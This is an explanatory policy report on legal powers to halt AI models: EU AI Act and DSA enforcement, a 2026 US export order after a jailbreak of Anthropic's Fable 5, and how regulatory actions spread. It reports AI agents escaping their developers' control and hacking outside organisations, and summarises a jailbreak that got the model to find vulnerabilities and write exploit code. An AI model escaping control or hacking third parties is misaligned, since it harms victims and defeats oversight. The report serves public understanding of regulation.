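If Italy's market surveillance authority thought ChatGPT was unsafe, it could ask the AI Office to investigate the system. The AI Office would then have up to four months to say whether it would act. Four months is far too long in an emergency, but the AI Office could answer sooner. The change doesn't affect the Garante's powers under the GDPR.

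The AI Office can issue one order for the whole EU, without waiting for 27 countries to accept a national measure. Under Article 75a, it has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and can inspect a company's premises in the EU. It must notify a country's authority before restricting a system on that country's market, but does not need the authority's consent. A company that disobeys a corrective order risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

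These powers cover the chatbot as a product. To stop developers from using the same model through OpenAI's API, the Commission would have to use its separate powers over models.

### Powers over general-purpose models

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. National authorities can ask it to act but cannot act themselves. The rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act sets out a series of steps:

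1. The scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert about a risk (Article 90). The panel can have up to 60 independent experts, and its members were in post from 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.
2. The Commission may request documents and information from the provider (Article 91).
3. It may evaluate the model, either because the documents do not settle whether the provider complies or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92).
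4. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, then request measures (Article 93).
5. It may fine the provider (Article 101).

When the European Commission evaluates a model, it can get much more access to it than most outside testers do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and the same access that employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

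*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

Only the request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an evaluation, so the Commission could, as the law is worded, ask for a model's withdrawal without having tested it. Any request must still be "necessary and appropriate", and the Commission would find it difficult to defend a withdrawal in court if it had little evidence of danger.

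A provider can avoid such a request by offering commitments during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may make these commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. In an emergency, a provider might offer to suspend its model while it builds a better safeguard.

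### Whether a provider can refuse a request

On the weaker of two readings, the word "request" in Article 93 means that the Commission can ask for a withdrawal but cannot order one. The same article allows it to make commitments binding "by decision", a phrase missing from the part on withdrawal. Article 75a also distinguishes a "simple request" for information, which a company may decline, from a decision, which it must obey.

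On the stronger reading, the provider has to comply. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. A recital to the Act, in the text published by SpringLex (2024), also describes providers' obligations as "enforceable, inter alia, through requests to take appropriate measures".

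Sources differ on what the AI Office can require. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the office may "require" measures to reduce risk but "request" a restriction, withdrawal or recall. The AI Office's FAQ draws the same distinction, but Christoph writes that the office can "require" all of them.

The stronger reading, that the request is binding, seems better, because it would be strange to fine a company for declining an optional request. Whether the request is binding also affects when a provider can go to court. EU courts hear challenges to acts that have binding legal effects, so a provider could challenge a binding request immediately. If the request were not binding, the provider might have to refuse it, wait to be fined and then challenge the fine.

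Even on the stronger reading, the Commission depends on the provider to switch the model off. Article 101 contains no daily penalty like the one for AI systems. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A provider that refused to withdraw a model could therefore keep it on sale for more than three weeks before any fine, and probably for months. Most large providers probably wouldn't try this because they do so much business in Europe, but a company with little revenue there might.

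### Interim measures and the fastest possible halt

The Commission gave itself a quicker option in the implementing regulation, which has been in force since 10 August 2026. Under Article 5(3), it can order interim measures against a provider by decision, including keeping a general-purpose model off the market. It must show three things:

- the matter is urgent
- there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects
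- there is a prima facie breach of the Act, meaning that one appears likely at first sight

The Commission can use this power only before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim order.

In theory, the Commission could halt a model across the EU on the day it learned of a danger, without the expert alert, the evaluation or the dialogue. Article 94 gives model providers the same right to a hearing that other companies have under market surveillance law, so the Commission could hear the provider afterwards if the matter was urgent enough.

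In practice, the Commission would need at least a few days to find a likely breach, because a dangerous capability does not in itself breach the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives the Commission a much better starting point than the GDPR would. If a simple jailbreak let someone use a model to build a cyber weapon, the Commission could argue that the provider's safeguards were inadequate. The provider might reply that it had tested the model thoroughly and that no safeguard is perfect.

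Older models are harder for the Commission to act against. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, so the Commission may be unable to cite a breach before then.

The interim power may also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither provision mentions halting a model, so a provider could argue that the Commission had created a power that Parliament and the member states never gave it. The Commission does have a precedent in *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures although the law at the time did not mention them.

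The draft that the Commission published in March 2026 already contained the interim power, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported. The final version kept the power and extended the time providers have to answer preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days.

Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would probably have to fine the provider for the underlying breach, or follow the order with an Article 93 request and fine the provider for refusing that request.

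### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it has mostly used them to ask questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these meetings, officials discuss with a provider how it handles risk. The AI Office planned to continue or even intensify the dialogues after August, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

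Some of those talks were already about serious incidents. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking by the companies' models, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which had not already been in informal contact with the AI Office.

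On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He did not announce that the Commission would use these powers. Cornelißen saw his reply as the Commission's first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

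According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts the Euronews report. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

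These formal requests do not restrict anyone's use of a model. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have requested a measure under Article 93, issued an interim order or fined a model provider.

That restraint is easy to defend, because withdrawing OpenAI's public models from the EU would not have stopped the company's internal agents. The Commission has not yet faced a case like the one in June 2026, where the concern was what customers could do with a model sold to the public.

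Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a company's internal testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers Constantin cites argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers.

The opposing argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. The provider could answer that it never planned a real-world test. The Commission has a stronger case if the escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, because the provider then had a duty to manage that model's risks.

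The AI Office may also have too few staff for an emergency. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, can help. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, Cornelißen reports. That should save time in a crisis, since the testers would not have to negotiate access first.

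### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a firmer legal basis for interim measures. Under Article 70, it can order them against a very large online platform or search engine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and a prima facie breach of the DSA. The order lasts for a set period, which the Commission can renew. A company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as well as daily penalties.

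The threat of an interim order can be enough to make a company suspend a service. On 22 April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. It was worried that the scheme was addictive, particularly for children, and that TikTok had not assessed this risk before launch. TikTok suspended the scheme two days later, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw it permanently from the EU legally binding.

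That was much faster than the AI Act's ordinary procedures. But the case concerned one feature in France and Spain that TikTok could drop without affecting its main service. A provider would have far more reason to resist an order against its best model.

A chatbot can come under Article 70 in two ways. It may be part of a service that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This is why the DSA covers Grok inside X. A chatbot that searches the web may also qualify as a search engine itself. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, which is above the threshold. However, the special rules apply only once the Commission has designated a service.

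The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public. A chatbot that only answers people privately, without searching the web, is unlikely to qualify, however many users it has. A model that developers reach through an API would not normally qualify either.

Article 70 of the DSA protects the users of the service, so it suits a case such as a chatbot that encourages teenagers to harm themselves. It fits less well if somebody uses the same chatbot to attack a hospital's computers, because most of the victims would be patients who might never have used the chatbot. The Commission could argue that the platform had failed to manage a wider risk to public security, but to act urgently it would still have to show serious damage to users.

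An order under Article 70 would also apply only to the platform. The Commission could make X switch off Grok within its social network, but it would need the AI Act to stop people from using the model elsewhere.

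## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending the company a letter under a 2018 law on exports. No court appears to have ruled on whether the controls were lawful. The European Commission has not yet halted any AI model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that do defensive cybersecurity work.

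| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the government about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users worldwide have lost access |
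| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives ask for an explanation |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

### From Amazon's report to the letter

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers. In the week of the release, Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested he raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all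 the leading models, including those from other companies.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had worked with government officials to test Fable 5 before its release and had received their approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

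### The law behind the letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its main instruction, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick said this was because military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Reuters reported that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

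The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS has often sent "is informed" letters to stop American firms from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public rules have often followed. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

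Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*:

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a rule about military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security

The rule on military intelligence is a poor fit for the order because it applies to certain countries, while the order also covered a Canadian programmer and a French bank. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department's best answer is probably that Anthropic could not tell which foreign customers might pass their access on.

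The power to set interim controls is a closer match, but an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The department also did not first go through the interagency review and public notice that another paragraph of the same section describes for identifying emerging technologies. It could argue that interim controls are meant for cases too urgent to wait for that process, though a court might ask when it planned to begin the process.

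Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available, an argument Harvard Law Review considers plausible. But the exception may not have helped, because the company had widely sold access to Fable 5 without publishing the model itself.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

A "foreign person" under these rules is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a German student in Boston as well as customers in Germany. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and any foreign user's continued access could have been a violation, so the company cut off everyone.

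The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but Anthropic probably could not have built a nationality check in one evening.

An export order is an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, because it doesn't directly restrict US citizens. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship, American hackers could have kept using Fable 5 while the order was in force.

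### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Critics of the order say Anthropic exports nothing when someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, because the weights stay on the server. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code.

Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's answer as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Users of Fable 5 never see its weights, design or source code.

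The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing the weights. In a process called distillation, a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a release.

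The government has a better argument based on what the model writes. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some software for cyberattacks. As Rozenshtein points out, that definition arguably covers an answer that explains how to build such software. On this theory, the dangerous information reaches a foreign person whether or not the weights do.

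But Lutnick's letter named the models without mentioning particular outputs, and most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

The order is on its firmest legal ground where it covers the model weights, which some of Anthropic's foreign employees could handle directly. That part of the order would not have stopped any customer from using Fable 5. The critics seem to have the stronger case on customers' use of the model.

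### How serious the jailbreak was

Neither side disputes that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The government's supporters saw the jailbreak as a failure of the only barrier between the public and Mythos 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities underneath, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic had made the danger sound plausible by repeatedly describing models of this class as too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards.

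Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Over the next two weeks it tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the code for the one exploit.

Anthropic also explained why a bypass of the safeguards need not be dangerous. To leave a margin for error, its classifiers block many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The company said Amazon's technique got only these harmless requests past the classifiers. Anthropic distinguishes this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

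Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people ask when defending their own software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the particular flaws Amazon reported. It named the models it tested, and the government has published no results that contradict it. However, almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or someone it consulted. The easy flaws in one report also don't show what the same technique might have found in harder targets. Anthropic later concluded that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but officials could not have established that within a day.

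Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives the best defence of acting early. If a government waits for proof that a model gives attackers an ability they don't already have, that ability may have spread too widely to recall by the time the proof arrives. Hoefer also warns that officials can check whether a model has a sensitive ability much more easily than they can compare it with everything else on the market. They may come to rely on the easier test, which nearly every frontier model would fail.

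The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Hoefer mentions a report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. That would better explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence. But the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

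### Whether officials first asked for a fix

Both sides agree that officials demanded action before sending the letter, and Fable 5 was still running when the letter arrived. The two sides disagree about what the officials asked for and how much the officials explained.

According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he declined. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter came almost three hours after that deadline.

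These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's managers told officials that the jailbreak was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things. An official who had just asked for a repair could well have taken that as a refusal. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

The offer of a fix meant little in practice, since nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. Anthropic could realistically either pause Fable 5 or keep it running, and it chose to keep it running. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In hindsight, a short voluntary pause might have been less damaging to Anthropic than the order, but it would have cut off every customer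 over a danger that officials had not described in writing.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks said the earlier dispute was not the reason for the order. The blogger Reece (2026) quoted Sacks's account but thought mutual mistrust must have influenced the decision.

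The government took no similar action against GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. An official told Axios that other models were not at Mythos's level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to put a model through government reviews, which OpenAI called unsustainable.

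Anthropic was the natural company to worry about because it had released the most capable hacking model. But the official's explanation holds only if the jailbreak gave people access to that model's exceptional abilities, and the government has shown no public evidence that it did. Just Security argued at the time that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, how a company could deal with it and whether other models faced the same restrictions. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

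### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. This sequence makes sense for an export authority, because it could name the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5.

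The department lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier stops a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick sent his letter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong".

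Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them
- to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared voluntary standard for frontier developers

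Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A common scale would give governments a standard to cite when they act. It would also favour Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since a jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can already do the same thing.

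CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No federal statute required developers to get approval before releasing a model. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

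The safety gain is uncertain. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the new classifier stops Fable 5 from doing something that other models still do, and it makes the model less useful to people who defend software. The promise of earlier testing may be worth more, because the next dispute could happen before any customers depend on the model.

### Challenges in court and in Congress

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It filed suit in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to vacate the order. The complaint called the harm to the company's business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

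MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency economic controls. The department lifted its controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company was asking the court to undo. The court does not appear to have ruled on the case.

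Four House members from both parties had written to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their 12 questions cover most of what remains unknown about the case. They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same ability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published any.

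Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," without confirming or denying that Jassy had raised concerns. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job and did not produce one.

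Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review and said that the law did not require one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy have a say in ordinary licence applications. The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter without their agreement, which is faster but means that nobody outside the department has to check the evidence first.

Members of both parties criticised this way of making policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to major decisions being issued in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he expected further rules on the release of frontier models.

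He also pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. When a member asked what would make the next company take part, Kessler said that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer could reasonably conclude from this answer that it was safer to volunteer.

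### Other federal powers

Commerce officials may have chosen export law because the alternatives were worse. Harvard Law Review examined several and found none that clearly supported an order like June's. The table also includes the June executive order and the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic.

| Power | What the government can do | Main weakness for halting a public model |
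| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings that involve foreign interests, including some cloud services to Russia | Congress exempted "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| Executive Order 13873 on information technology | Restrict technology connected with foreign adversaries | Its authors designed it for imports into the United States |
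| The export-control list | Require licences for a whole class of technology | BIS rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights in May 2025 |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Test new models before release | Developers take part voluntarily |
| "Supply chain risk" designation | Keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems | The public can go on using the product |

The supply-chain designation began with the dispute over military uses of Claude. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could have lost many large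 customers under the ban, but the ban would not have taken any model offline.

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one of the designations was unlawful. She found the government's record "slim" and noted that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her decision gives some support to the suspicion that a grudge motivated the June order, though she was ruling on a different government action under a different law.

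On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The decision supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Fable 5 will remain on sale to all other customers even if Anthropic loses again.

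## How one regulator's action spreads to others

The US order of June 2026 affected every country at once because Anthropic could not separate the users covered by the order from everyone else. Most halts start with a regulator acting in its own country, and people elsewhere notice only if other regulators follow or the provider also changes its service outside that country. When several regulators act against the same model within a few weeks, they may be following the first one, or they may all be reacting to the same news.

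### Four ways an action can spread

One regulator's action can lead to changes in other countries in four ways:

- Other regulators learn something new from it, such as a data leak they had not heard about.
- They copy its legal argument, which is easiest if they enforce the same law.
- Politicians and journalists press them to explain why the model is still available at home.
- The provider changes or stops the service everywhere, leaving other regulators with little to order.

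It is hard to tell whether one regulator followed another or both acted independently. Suppose a chatbot leaks its users' conversations on Monday, Italy blocks it on Wednesday and Spain opens an investigation on Friday. Spain's regulator may have followed Italy's, or it may have been responding to the leak itself and needed until Friday to act. The same uncertainty applies to the national groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

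A regulator's actions before the first halt are better evidence of why it acted. If it had already written to the company, it was probably responding to the event itself, although the halt may have pushed it to go further. If its officials asked the first regulator for its file, or relied on facts that regulator had published, then information spread between them. Regulators who copy an argument will probably cite the same legal provisions and set similar conditions. Political pressure is a likely explanation when ministers demand action and the regulator acts soon afterwards without new evidence. A change by the provider is the easiest explanation to check, because users see it even in countries whose regulators did nothing.

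The later actions in this table are follow-on actions only if the first one helped cause them, which is often doubtful.

| Case | First action | Later actions | Days after the first | Legal powers | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy limits data processing, 30 March | Canada opens an investigation | 5 | Privacy law | OpenAI restored access in Italy on 28 April |
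| | | Spain opens an investigation | 14 | | |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Italy limits data processing, 30 January | Taiwan bars it from government use | 1 | Privacy law, governments' control of their own devices, and the EU's Digital Services Act | Downloads resumed in South Korea on 28 April |
| | | Australia bars it from government devices | 5 | | |
| | | South Korea secures a halt to new downloads | 16 | | |
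| | | Berlin's regulator reports the app to Apple and Google | 148 | | |
| Grok, 2026 | Indonesia blocks it, 10 January | Malaysia blocks it | 1 | Internet-content rules, Britain's Online Safety Act, the Digital Services Act and privacy law | The blocks ended within weeks, but Ofcom's investigation was still open in October |
| | | Ofcom opens an investigation | 2 | | |
| | | European Commission opens an investigation | 16 | | |
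| | | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation | 24 | | |
| Fable 5, 2026 | US imposes export controls, 12 June | The EU and Canada respond publicly, but order no halt | 2 | Export-control law | The US lifted the controls on 30 June |

### ChatGPT in 2023

Other regulators reacted to Italy's order mostly by asking questions. Within days, the French and Irish data-protection authorities had contacted the Garante to learn the basis for the order. Germany's federal commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, said a similar block was possible there in principle, while Sweden's authority said it had no plans for one. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April after a complaint that OpenAI was using personal information without consent. Spain's authority opened one on 13 April, the day the European Data Protection Board set up its ChatGPT task force.

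No other country appears to have copied Italy's block. Any other EU regulator could have issued the same order on the same grounds, since they all enforce the GDPR and OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU at the time. None did, which suggests they were not convinced the matter was urgent, or preferred to see what OpenAI would offer Italy first.

Regulators in Paris and Madrid lost little by waiting. OpenAI made its new opt-out form available throughout Europe, so they got one of the benefits of the Italian order without blocking anyone's access. This is good evidence that the order's effects spread through the provider, although OpenAI had already begun some work on its privacy documents.

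South Korea appears to have acted independently. In July 2023 its Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to promptly report the March leak, which had exposed information about 687 people in South Korea. The PIPC would have had the same grounds for a fine if Italy had done nothing. Its case also concerned the leak, which was not among the breaches the Garante alleged in its emergency order.

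### DeepSeek in 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, a day after the app disappeared from the Italian app stores, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

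Several governments then told their staff not to use DeepSeek. Taiwan did so on 31 January and Australia on 4 February, and some South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers the same week. These bans came soon after the Italian order but probably owed little to it, because the governments were worried about national security rather than whether DeepSeek had a proper privacy notice. Taiwan already restricted Chinese technology in government, and Australia had banned TikTok from official devices in 2023. Device bans are also easy to issue, because a government can tell civil servants which software to use without a finding against the company. They apply only to government use, so the public can keep using the product.

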